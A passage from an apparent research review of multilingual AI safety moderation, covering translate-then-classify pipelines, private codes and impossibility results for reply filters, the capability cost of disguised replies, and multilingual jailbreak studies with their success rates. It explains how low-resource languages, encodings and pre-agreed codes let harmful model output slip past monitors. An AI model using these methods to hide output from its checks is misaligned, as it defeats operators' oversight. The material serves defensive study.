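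The models' refusal rates were as high as 69 per cent for the English prompts and as low as zero for the Yoruba ones. Under the rule used in *Minionese*, a model that refused nothing would have a success rate of 100 per cent. But the native speakers found that the models had often failed to understand the prompts. Aya 101, which was trained on 101 languages, showed understanding of only 28 per cent of the Yoruba prompts.

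The models still produced harmful content in these languages. In Nigerian Pidgin, the rate of harmful content reached 50 per cent, compared with a maximum of 63 per cent in English. Anyanwu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. The annotators recorded understanding and harm separately, so they could distinguish dangerous help from confused responses.

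The study does not measure how translation affects the verdict, because the annotators judged only the original replies. Translating the same replies and running an English classifier on them would produce verdicts to compare with the annotators' judgments. The comparison would also show whether the classifier misses harmful replies that are useful or mainly ones that are confused.

Reading every reply takes a lot of work. With six models and 400 prompts, each pair of annotators had 2,400 replies to score. An operator could have native speakers read a random sample instead, but the sample must include replies that the check labelled safe. If they read only flagged replies, they can find false alarms but not harmful replies that the check missed.

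A single native speaker's judgement can also be wrong. In Yoon and colleagues' study, when neither the human nor the judge called a tie, native Korean speakers agreed with the judge on which answer was more helpful about 88 per cent of the time, and native Chinese speakers about 90 per cent. The human may have been mistaken in some of the remaining cases. With two annotators per language, a study can measure how often people disagree with each other.

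Native speakers may also recognise harm that an English classifier would miss even in a perfect translation. The Nigerian study includes ethnic stereotypes that depend on local history, and a classifier trained mostly on American examples might label them safe. To separate this problem from translation loss, researchers could give the classifier a careful human translation of each reply it missed. If it flags the human version, the machine translation probably caused the miss. Otherwise, a better translator would not have helped.

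## Replies in mixed languages and in code

If a moderator's translation system mistranslates Swahili, the operator can look for a better one. Millions of people know both Swahili and English, so how to translate between them is public knowledge even when a particular system does it badly. With a private code, the moderator may not know how to decode the text at all, and no translation data exists for a code that one user made up.

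*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's safety classifiers, notes that some disguised replies make no sense without the request that produced them. Others, such as text in standard base64 encoding, are readable on their own. Many disguises fall somewhere between these two.

| Form of the reply | Who can know the way back to English | What the moderator needs |
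|---|---|---|
| Low-resource language | Anyone, though software may compute it badly | A better translator |
| Several languages mixed | Anyone, part by part | A way to find the parts and translate each one |
| Standard encoding | Anyone, and software can compute it exactly | Software that recognises the encoding |
| Code defined in the request | Anyone who sees the request | The request |
| Code agreed beforehand | Only the user and the model | The key |

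### When a reply mixes languages

A pipeline that assigns one language to a whole text can mishandle part of a mixed-language text. Suppose a user in Nairobi asks a chatbot to draft a message to a friend, and it writes, "Nimechoka, let's meet kesho after work" ("I'm tired, let's meet tomorrow after work"). If the language detector labels the message English, the pipeline skips the translator and the classifier receives two untranslated Swahili words. If the detector labels it Swahili, the translator may copy the English words, leave them out or misread them as Swahili. These errors matter little in this message, but they could cause the classifier to miss a threat in another.

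Words that look the same in two languages also cause errors. "Gift" is German for poison, so if a mostly English sentence mentions putting "Gift" in someone's tea, a system that treats the whole sentence as English misreads the word as a present.

Linguists call this kind of mixing code-switching, and bilingual people often do it without trying to hide anything. Some of the Urdu posts in Kara-Isitt and colleagues' study, for example, mixed in English. An operator therefore can't treat mixed text as a sign of an attack. If the pipeline fails closed whenever it can't identify a single language, bilingual users will lose many harmless replies.

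Upadhayay and Behzadan reported in 2024 that mixing languages could get harmful content past models' safeguards. X-Guard translates mixed text one piece at a time.

Piecewise translation should work well when the language changes between sentences. It is harder when the language changes within a sentence, because a translator given a single word has no context to interpret it. The language can even change within a word. A Swahili speaker may say "nimedownload" for "I have downloaded", attaching a Swahili beginning to an English verb, and a system that cuts only between words cannot separate the two.

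Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 100 mixed-language requests, half of them harmful, which drew on Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard labelled 83 per cent correctly, compared with 62 per cent for Llama Guard 3, which classifies the text without translating it.

Accuracy alone does not show how many harmful requests got through, but the paper also gives F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms. For each system, the two figures are consistent only if its errors were all misses or all false alarms. Misses seem more likely, since the researchers describe existing guard models as struggling to detect such requests. In that case, X-Guard would have caught 33 of the 50 harmful requests, a large improvement on Llama Guard's 12, but still missed about a third. All 100 requests followed a single template, so the test is weak evidence about replies in which two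 languages mix naturally.

### What X-Guard loses in translation

X-Guard's larger test did use replies, each in a single language. The researchers took 500 English replies from a model without safety restrictions, and a panel of other models voted on whether each one was safe. The researchers then machine-translated the replies into 132 languages. X-Guard translated them back into English and classified the results.

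| | English originals (%) | Other languages, translated into English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 97.2 | 70.4 |
| Harmful replies caught | 96 | 65 |
| Harmless replies labelled unsafe | 1 | 23 |

Both columns use the same classifier on essentially the same replies, so most of the difference must come from translation, which increased both misses and false alarms.

These figures also give a rough estimate of *t*, the share of harmful replies whose harmful meaning survives translation. If the classifier flags none of the replies that lose that meaning, *t* is 0.65 ÷ 0.96, or about 68 per cent. If it flags them as often as it flags harmless replies, then 0.65 = 0.96*t* + 0.23(1 − *t*), and *t* is about 58 per cent. Translation would therefore have removed the harmful meaning from between 32 and 42 per cent of the harmful replies.

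That loss may be higher than a real moderator would see, because these replies were translated twice, into the other language and back. A reply that a chatbot writes directly in Nepali is translated only once. But X-Guard's translator was trained on Google's translations, and a chatbot's own phrasing might differ from them.

The translator was much weaker in the languages that the researchers added. They measured its quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Its score averaged 39.7 in the languages that the original mBART-50 model covered and 19.1 in the added ones, which had averaged 3.6 before the extra training.

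X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 in Hindi (85.0 per cent against 72.8) and Thai (81.0 against 75.0), and slightly more accurate in German and Portuguese. It was less accurate in French (70.4 against 87.2), Spanish (70.8 against 80.6) and Italian (73.1 against 80.4). Other systems translate French and Spanish into English very well, so X-Guard's small translator was probably the weak point there, and a stronger one might remove much of the gap.

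### A theorem about unknown codes

A stronger translator does not help when a reply is written in a private code. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes conditions under which no check that reads only the reply can separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

The theorem starts with all the strings that a model could write, up to some maximum length. The operator chooses a set *P* of permissible strings. If a reply *x* is in *P*, the user sees it. If not, the user sees something else from *P*, such as "I am unable to answer". The theorem covers rules about what a string means, such as a ban on explaining how to commit tax fraud, but not rules about its form, such as a ban on listed slurs.

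The next requirement is called the invariance of semantic censorship. Let *g* be a code, meaning a reversible rule that turns each string into another, and let *g*⁻¹ be the rule that turns it back. If *x* is impermissible, then *g*(*x*) must be impermissible too whenever the recipient knows *g*⁻¹, because an encoded guide to tax fraud is just as useful to someone who can decode it.

The theorem also assumes that the model can follow instructions for any such code, so that it can write *g*(*x*) in place of *x*. It states that if the recipient may know a code that the moderator does not, *P* must be either empty or the set of all strings, which means the operator has to forbid everything or permit everything.

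A model with only four possible replies is enough to show why:

- A: "Boil the water first."
- B: "Add the flour slowly."
- C: "Stir well."
- D: "Turn back the odometer before the sale."

The operator wants to forbid D and permit the rest, so *P* contains A, B and C. The proof shows that this choice contradicts the requirement.

1. Take a code that swaps A and D and leaves B and C alone. By the assumption about ability, the model can use it.
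2. The moderator sees A. The model may have meant A, or it may have meant D and encoded it.
3. The recipient may know the code. To that recipient, A has the same content as D, so the invariance requirement makes A impermissible.
4. But A is in *P*, which is a contradiction.

Codes that swap D with B, or D with C, rule out B and C in the same way, so the operator can permit nothing. The only alternative is to permit all four replies, which leaves no forbidden string for a code to hide. Glukhov and colleagues' general proof uses groups of strings instead of single strings. The permitted and forbidden groups are equally large, and a code turns each forbidden string into a permitted one.

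### Testing the theorem against a real moderator

The result depends mainly on the third step. The moderator knows only that the recipient *may* have the code, but the proof treats the reply as forbidden, as if the recipient did have it. "Permissible" therefore in effect means "harmless to every possible recipient", a worst-case standard that hardly any useful text could meet.

A moderator could instead estimate the probability that a particular A conceals a D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four-reply model serves a million people, each of whom gets one reply. A thousand of them have private codes and want D, and their codes are equally likely to turn it into any of the four strings. Among everyone else, 30 per cent get A. The moderator sees about 299,700 ordinary As and 250 disguised Ds. About one A in 1,200 is harmful, and the operator could reasonably show them all. The theorem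 gives no such probabilities, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how often a check will fail in practice.

But a low average error can still be unacceptable if the rare failures are very harmful. In the example, a check that blocks only D lets the disguised message through for 750 of the 1,000 people who want it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a lower bound on the expected loss. If α is the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ is the adversary's chance of getting a forbidden reply past the check, and λ is the smallest loss that such a reply causes, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however accurate the check is on ordinary traffic. Here α is 0.001 and σ is 0.75, so the bound is 0.00075λ. Whether that is acceptable depends on λ, which is much smaller for odometer fraud than for a weapon.

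Amer and colleagues also prove that a perfect check always exists in principle for replies up to a fixed length, which seems to contradict their other conclusion. The forbidden strings form a finite list, so software can look up each reply. In the example, that check blocks D and shows the other three.

The two results are consistent because they concern different kinds of policy. Amer and colleagues point out that their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues' depends on what the recipient can decode. An operator could perfectly enforce a ban on the string D and still let someone who reads A as D learn everything D contains. Anyone who wants to keep information from people, not just block certain strings, faces the harder problem that Glukhov and colleagues describe.

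The assumption about the model's ability may also not hold for existing models, which often make arithmetic mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged this but thought that tools such as code interpreters could make up for it. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, points to GPT-4's skill at encrypting its own output. The objection weakens the theorem more than the threat, because an imperfect model could still encode many replies well enough.

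Real codes are also easier to notice than the one in the example, which disguises fraud as fluent advice on porridge. Glukhov and colleagues expect that attackers usually won't know which replies the operator permits, so they will need codes that work without that knowledge. Most such codes would produce text that looks like nonsense. An operator could withhold any text that it can't translate or decode, but this would also block harmless puzzles and unusual file formats.

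The theorem covers only checks that read the reply alone, and this is its most important limit for a deployed system. A user who makes up a code normally has to explain it to the model in the request. If the request says to swap A and D, a reply of A is as suspicious as a reply of D, so a classifier that reads both the request and the reply may catch what a check on the reply alone would miss. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their result would not apply to such a check. They maintain that other problems would remain, because no algorithm can predict from a program's text everything the program will do, and a user could assemble something harmful from several innocent replies.

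A translate-then-moderate pipeline that checks only the reply loses this advantage and gives the translator a task it wasn't trained for. A translation model that receives an unfamiliar code might copy it, loop or invent a sentence, and an English classifier is unlikely to flag any of these outputs.

### Codes agreed beforehand

If the user and the model agreed on a code in advance, the code need not appear in the request. The argument about the four replies then applies even if the moderator reads the request, because the moderator still cannot tell whether A stands for D. The moderator can withhold nonsense and estimate probabilities, but cannot learn what A means by reading more of the exchange.

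Ordinary chatbot users would find this hard to arrange, because the model has to learn the code from somewhere. If a user explained it earlier in the conversation, the moderator can read the explanation. Otherwise, someone must have taught the model the code during training, or the system must carry it over from an earlier conversation.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a user and a model that share a secret key. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), they show how to build a model that produces harmful output in response to requests that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones. This is the closest formal result to a code agreed beforehand, but it concerns filters on requests and requires the model to cooperate with the malicious user.

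*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) also proves a result about filters on replies. It covers filters that see both the request and the reply, even ones that use more computing power than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, someone could build a model whose harmful replies no efficient filter could distinguish from a harmless model's replies.

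This result is stronger than Glukhov and colleagues' theorem in one way, because it holds even when the filter can read the request. But Ball and colleagues construct the measure of harm along with the model, and computing that measure may take far more time than either the filter or the model has. They compare it to judging a reply by its long-term effects in the world, and give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The result is therefore a warning about models designed to deceive. It does not show how well a filter would work against an ordinary chatbot that writes in code because a user told it to.

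### What a disguise costs the model

A moderator who cannot read a code may still benefit from the model's difficulty in using it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this difficulty with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. They applied two jailbreaks that disguise the reply, and they let the model reason before it chose an answer. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

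| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Points above guessing | Share of that margin kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2 | 49.2 | 100 |
| Less costly disguise | 49.0 | 24.0 | 49 |
| More costly disguise | 32.3 | 7.3 | 15 |

With the disguise that lowered accuracy more, the model did little better than guessing. Both jailbreaks also split the request into fragments that the model had to reassemble, so the disguised reply was not the only cause. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose from disguising only its answer to a plain question.

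An operator who estimates the risk from an average disguise will underestimate what a persistent attacker can get. An attacker with both disguises can choose the one that leaves the model with 49 per cent accuracy, provided it gets past the check, and can then keep looking for a better one. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that attackers can probably find new disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

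Zhu and colleagues studied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used codes to disguise text. When they ranked the jailbreaks for each model from smallest to largest loss, the losses stayed flat for part of the list and then rose sharply. Stronger models had losses close to zero on more of the jailbreaks.

Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost far less of its ability than Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the difference seems to come from how well the models decode requests. In a review of transcripts from three models, success at decoding a request correlated strongly with performance on the question (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

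Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found models struggled to reason in a code even when they could translate it accurately. A model that reasons in ordinary language first and encodes only its conclusion would avoid most of that difficulty. This may help explain why Opus 4.6 lost so little performance when it could reason before replying.

Small errors also add up over a long reply. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and the model encodes each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. It will encode the whole procedure correctly in about 67 per cent of replies. A stronger model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will do so in 98 per cent. Multiple-choice tests miss most of this effect because they score only the final letter, so they may understate how much a disguise reduces a weaker model's accuracy on the long replies that an attacker would want.

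It is less clear whether performance falls more on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues found an average relative loss of 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0 per cent on a biology test that depends mostly on recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 per cent on average. However, Nikolić and colleagues found no apparent link between difficulty and loss when they gave Llama 3.1 70B mathematics problems ranging from school to advanced competition level. These results may not conflict, because the mathematics problems all required some reasoning, whereas the biology test required almost none.

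Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models and used harmless questions, but they expect the trend to hold for other model families. They advise developers not to rely on this loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release. The same caution applies to a moderator who counts on a chatbot's weak Igbo to make harmful answers unusable.

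## Changing the language of the reply compared with changing the language of the request

An attacker who fails in English can change the language of the request, the reply or both. Most research on language and safety has changed the language of the request, so much of the evidence that people cite for output-side evasion is about requests, not replies. The table compares changing only the request's language with changing only the reply's, while the other stays in English.

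| | Foreign request, English reply | English request, foreign reply |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Input-side jailbreak | Output-side evasion |
| What has to fail | The model's safety training and any filter on requests | The check on replies |
| What the moderator can read without a translator | The reply | The request |
| What the user needs | A way to write the request, such as a public translator | A better understanding of the reply than the moderator's translator provides |
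| What repairs it | Safety training and request filters that cover more languages | A better translator, or a classifier that reads the original reply or the request as well |

If a user asks in Swahili for an English answer, the English classifier can check that answer without translation. Asking in English for a Swahili answer avoids this direct check, but the model's safety training is usually strongest in English, so the attacker needs some other way to make it comply with the harmful request.

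Filters on requests can also fail when the language changes. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guard models that approve or block the steps an AI agent takes for a user. Translating the user's request changed up to 12.1 per cent of a guard's verdicts. For some guards, the main change was that they blocked harmless steps they had allowed in English. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had a statistically significant loss of recall. One of these, Nemotron Nano 9B, lost 3.7 percentage points in Swahili and 7.4 in Amharic.

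### One conversation can use both routes

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Swahili will often get a Swahili answer, so the moderator has no English text to check. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, two open models answered in the language of the prompt on at least 94.6 per cent of safety items. Changing the language of the request therefore tends to change the language of the reply too, whether or not the user intends it.

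An invented example shows why this makes success rates hard to interpret. A model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests written in English and 10 per cent of those written in Swahili, whichever language it answers in. The check on replies misses 5 per cent of harmful answers in English and 25 per cent in Swahili. The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 harmful requests.

| Request | Reply | Harmful replies written | Harmful replies shown |
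|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 200 | 10 |
| Swahili | English | 1,000 | 50 |
| English | Swahili | 200 | 50 |
| Swahili | Swahili | 1,000 | 250 |

Changing only the language of the request or only the language of the reply results in five times as many harmful replies being shown, and changing both results in 25 times as many. A researcher who compares only the first and last rows cannot tell how much each change contributed.

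Most published studies compare those two rows. They usually stop at the third column because they record what the model wrote without running a separate check on it. Their success rates therefore measure how often the model complied, not how often a check on its replies would have failed.

Nawal and colleagues ran separate experiments on the request and the reply, which allow a rough comparison. Multiplying how often each of their four commercial models fetched the web page by how often its answer was then harmful gives the share of all requests that led to a harmful answer. Translating the request into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili raised the average share from about 18 per cent to 38 per cent. Keeping the request in English but requiring an answer in one of those languages raised it from about 18 per cent to 19 per cent.

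Much of the first increase came from models fetching pages they would otherwise have declined. In Igbo, the commercial models fetched the page for 73.3 per cent of harmful requests, up from 39.1 per cent in English. Their rate for harmless requests stayed near 95 per cent, so they were worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

But these models mostly replied in the language of the translated request, so the 38 per cent includes any effect of the reply's language. To isolate the effect of the request's language, the researchers would have had to translate the request and require a reply in English.

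### The 2023 results

The best-known result on changing the language of the request comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. It used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. People then labelled each reply a bypass if it engaged with the request, a rejection if it refused, and unclear if it was nonsensical or fit neither label. The table gives the percentages for English and the four low-resource languages.

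| Language | Bypass | Rejection | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

The study's headline figure of 79 per cent counts an instruction as successful if any of the four languages produced a bypass, so it applies to an attacker who tries all four. The best single language reached only 53 per cent. If success in one language had no bearing on success in another, trying all four would succeed about 84 per cent of the time, which is close to the headline figure.

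Many of the unclear replies came from GPT-4 misunderstanding the request. It often named the request's language or translated the request into English instead of answering. In response to a request for a hacking script, it took "script" to mean a play.

Every bypass in the study still looked harmful after translation into English. GPT-4 had failed to refuse these requests, but back-translation might well have caught its replies. Output-side evasion requires a reply to lose its harmful meaning in translation, and the labellers would have marked such a reply as unclear or a rejection.

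Deng and colleagues found much lower rates for the same version of GPT-4. Without a jailbreak instruction, it gave unsafe replies to 10.16 per cent of requests in their three low-resource languages and 3.60 per cent in their three high-resource ones. The choice of languages explains at least part of the gap between the studies. Deng and colleagues' main test did not include Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Both studies tested Bengali and found similar rates, 13.27 per cent in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* and 12.7 per cent in Deng and colleagues' test, although they used different requests.

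An attacker who tried all of the languages would have received at least one unsafe reply for 27.30 per cent of requests to GPT-4 and 44.76 per cent of requests to ChatGPT.

The jailbreak instruction had a much larger effect than translation. In English, it raised the unsafe rate from under 1 per cent to 72.06 per cent for ChatGPT and 28.25 per cent for GPT-4. Using other languages as well added an average of 8.86 percentage points for ChatGPT and 12.46 for GPT-4. With the instruction, the amount of text available in a language had little effect on the unsafe rate.

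Confusing these two scenarios can exaggerate later progress. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that recent models rarely gave harmful answers to translated requests. They contrast this with a rate of 83.49 per cent for ChatGPT in Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues. But ChatGPT's rate for Swahili requests alone was 7.94 per cent, so the higher figure presumably comes from the test with the jailbreak instruction.

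### Single requests and long conversations

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They machine-translated the requests that Deng and colleagues had used and kept the 47 that passed a strict translation-quality check. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10 per cent of the time: 17.4 per cent in Zulu and 13.0 per cent in Swahili. Language clearly affected whether answers were irrelevant or nonsensical, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they were harmful. With so few requests, 13 per cent is about six answers, and the statistical test could easily have missed a modest effect.

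The researchers then tried 55 longer conversations, in which the user approaches a harmful goal over several messages. These came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English against other defences. The table gives the average percentage of conversations that produced harmful content, first with scripted messages (machine-translated for the other languages) and then with fluent speakers who could adapt their messages.

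| Language | Scripted messages | Human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73 | 88.05 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35 | 89.39 |
| Swahili | 62.34 | 63.33 |
| Zulu | 49.09 | 61.74 |
| Xhosa | 45.71 | 58.02 |

The scripted conversations worked best in English, so the step-by-step approach was responsible for the high rates, and translation tended to reduce them.

Poor translation probably held the attacks back in Zulu and Xhosa, since the models produced more gibberish in those languages. Marx and Dunaiski blame translation because human speakers did better there, but human speakers also improved the English rate by 15.32 points, more than in either Zulu or Xhosa, even though English needed no translation. The speakers could respond to what the model had just written, and they used only three of the seven models. Either difference could account for much of their success.

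Other tests of long conversations also suggest that changing the language has no consistent effect. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents in seven languages. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu.

### A high bypass rate without a less safe model

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports much higher bypass rates for translated requests, with means ranging from 21.9 to 44.4 per cent. The study tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and counted only requests that a model had answered safely in English.

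This measure leaves out requests that already produced unsafe answers in English. That makes sense for studying translation, but it means that the measure counts only changes from safe to unsafe. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 30 of 100 requests in English and to 30 of the same 100 in Swahili, with chance deciding which ones. About 21 of the 70 requests that it answered safely in English would then get unsafe answers in Swahili. The bypass rate would be 30 per cent, even though the model is equally safe in both languages, because the measure leaves out the other 21 or so requests that changed from unsafe to safe.

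Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same research. Welo Data, which sells multilingual testing, reports that unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 points in the worst-affected models and by less than 6 points in models that were already unsafe everywhere. The larger increases are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The company says its prompts included harmful, controversial and safe ones, so the results are harder to compare with those of tests that used only harmful requests.

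Broken translations may also explain part of the pattern across language families in *Global Security Blind Spots*, although differences between models remained under every control. The ranking of models is less reliable. The study calculated bypass rates in three ways that were meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

### Models that are less safe in English

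Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that 22 of 61 model configurations were most vulnerable in English. A configuration is a model at a particular randomness setting, so the 61 are not independent models. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The team used Deng and colleagues' requests in ten languages, collected ten answers to each, and had GPT-5.2 grade the answers.

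Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0 per cent of the time in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. Weak Bengali appears to explain little of this gap, because an automated audit found that Grok had failed to understand only 2.2 per cent of requests overall, and correcting for those cases changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. DeepSeek's reversal matters less in practice, because its unsafe rate across all languages was only about 3 per cent. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the 2023 studies.

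The requests also affected which models showed the reversal. In a second test, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but those 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than in the first test.

Zhang and colleagues separated these influences with a statistical model from educational testing, where it helps distinguish an able student from an easy exam. The chance that a model answers a request safely in a given language is

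P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. The request's difficulty in English is β, the language's general difficulty is γ, and τ is any extra difficulty specific to this request in this language. The factor α reflects how well the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

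This formula helps explain why tests of different models disagree, because the same added difficulty can reduce the share of safe answers more in a less safe model. If α is 1, β and δ are 0, and translation adds 1 to the difficulty, a model with a general safety of 2 falls from 88 per cent safe answers in English to 73 per cent in translation. A model with a general safety of 4 falls only from 98 to 95 per cent.

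Recent results fit this pattern for some developers. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated Deng and colleagues' test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages was at most one percentage point. Results for open models still vary. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested models in 59 languages. Translating the requests raised Olmo's failure rate from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but Llama failed most often in English.

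### Requests that change in translation

A jailbreak designed for English may be less effective in another language. The main test in *ROK-FORTRESS* has 1,235 tasks in English and Korean about threats such as terrorism and fraud. Models tended to give less harmful answers in Korean. Lee and colleagues then removed the role-play and other tricks, leaving only the direct requests. Commercial models remained slightly safer in Korean, but open models became less safe in Korean than in English. Studies of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they translate elaborate jailbreaks or plain requests.

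Even professional translations contain errors that affect the results. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues checked 945 of Deng and colleagues' translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. One changed hot-wiring a car to warming it. An explanation of how to warm a car is harmless, but a grader who expects a refusal may mark it as unsafe. Such errors were more common than chance would predict among the requests with the largest unexplained language gaps.

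Across all the requests, though, translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in those gaps. Marx and Dunaiski found a correlation of up to 0.92 between translation quality and successful jailbreaks, but the two results concern different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared requests within each language, and most of their translations were good. Marx and Dunaiski found their lowest success rates in the two languages with the worst machine translation, and errors had more chances to disrupt their long conversations than a single request.

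Some requests were also not clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of Deng and colleagues' 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number. If refusals of such requests count as safe, the scoring rewards excessive caution.

### One model in one language, with four results

How a study counts successes can matter more than the language. Four studies have tested Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) and Ifebi and colleagues both used the guard model WildGuard to grade English translations of the replies. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used an automated judge, and Anyanwu and colleagues used native speakers.

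| Study | What counted as a success | Result in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues | No refusal, according to WildGuard | 100% |
| *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* | Compliance, according to WildGuard | 82.9% |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Unsafe content, according to an automated judge | About 9% |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | Harmful content, according to native speakers | 23 points lower than in English |

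The studies used different requests, which could explain some of the spread. But most of it probably comes from Llama's weak Yoruba, which is how Anyanwu and colleagues explain their lower rate. Its confused replies make the model look almost defenceless in a test that counts refusals, but safer than in English in a test that looks for harmful content.

Comparisons over time can go wrong for the same reason. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests in five other languages, or 9.3 per cent. It contrasts this with the 79 per cent reported for GPT-4 in 2023, and suggests that two more years of safety training may explain the fall. But the 79 per cent came from a different model and counted a request as a success if it worked in any of four languages. The fall is smaller when measured against the 2023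 rates for individual low-resource languages, which ranged from 16 to 53 per cent, though that comparison is still between different models.

The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) judged replies in their original languages, after preliminary tests found this more accurate than translating them first. But automated judges can make mistakes on original text too, and not only in languages with little data. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test by several governments that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated judges differed substantially from human experts in several of those languages, with the largest gaps in Telugu and Japanese.

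## Defences and what they cost

A moderation check that translates replies into English can miss a harmful one because the translation loses the harmful content or because the classifier fails to recognise what remains. An operator can improve the translation or check something that needs no translation, such as the original reply, an English request or the model's internal activity. A more drastic option is to stop the model from answering in languages that the check handles badly.

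### Repairing the translation

Translator refusals are the easiest failure to fix. An operator can use a conventional translator, which rarely refuses, or train a language model further on translation, as in *Translate, then Detect*. Filters like those in *HaloGuard 1.0* can catch most of the refusals and repetitive outputs that remain. But they don't recover the reply's meaning, so the operator still has to decide what to do with the reply.

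Withholding every reply that can't be translated, known as failing closed, is safe but blocks many harmless replies. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 Amharic replies are harmful, and the translator fails on 8 per cent of both harmful and harmless replies. Failing closed withholds 800 replies, of which 796 are harmless. If the operator first sends those 800 to a second translator that can translate three-quarters of them, the classifier can check 600 as usual. Only 200 are then withheld, of which 199 are harmless, but the operator has to run 800 extra translations.

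A fallback like this does nothing about softened translations, which raise no error. To catch those, the operator would have to translate every reply twice and block it if the classifier flagged either version. Let the two pipelines miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful replies and wrongly flag shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, then

share missed = *m*₁*m*₂

share wrongly flagged = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

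X-Guard missed 35 per cent of harmful replies in translation and flagged 23 per cent of harmless ones. Adding a second pipeline with the same error rates but independent errors, and flagging any reply that either pipeline flags, would cut the misses to about 12 per cent and raise the false alarms to about 41 per cent. In practice, translators share some mistakes, so both rates would change less than this.

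A stronger translator could reduce both kinds of error. When GPT-4.1 translated the commercial models' replies for Nawal and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same, even in Igbo. But the operator would have to pay to run a large model on every foreign-language reply. Chatbots usually show a reply as the model writes it, but a translator needs at least a full sentence to work on, so a Swahili speaker would also wait longer for each part of an answer than an English speaker.

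### Judging the reply in its own language

A multilingual guard model avoids translation loss and can check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small guard (0.8 billion parameters) that reads the user's request and then, after each token of the reply, estimates the probability that the reply is unsafe. The multilingual version flags the reply after three consecutive estimates of at least 0.675, and the operator's software can then stop the reply. The user may already have seen the start of the harmful passage, so Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of text where the stakes are high.

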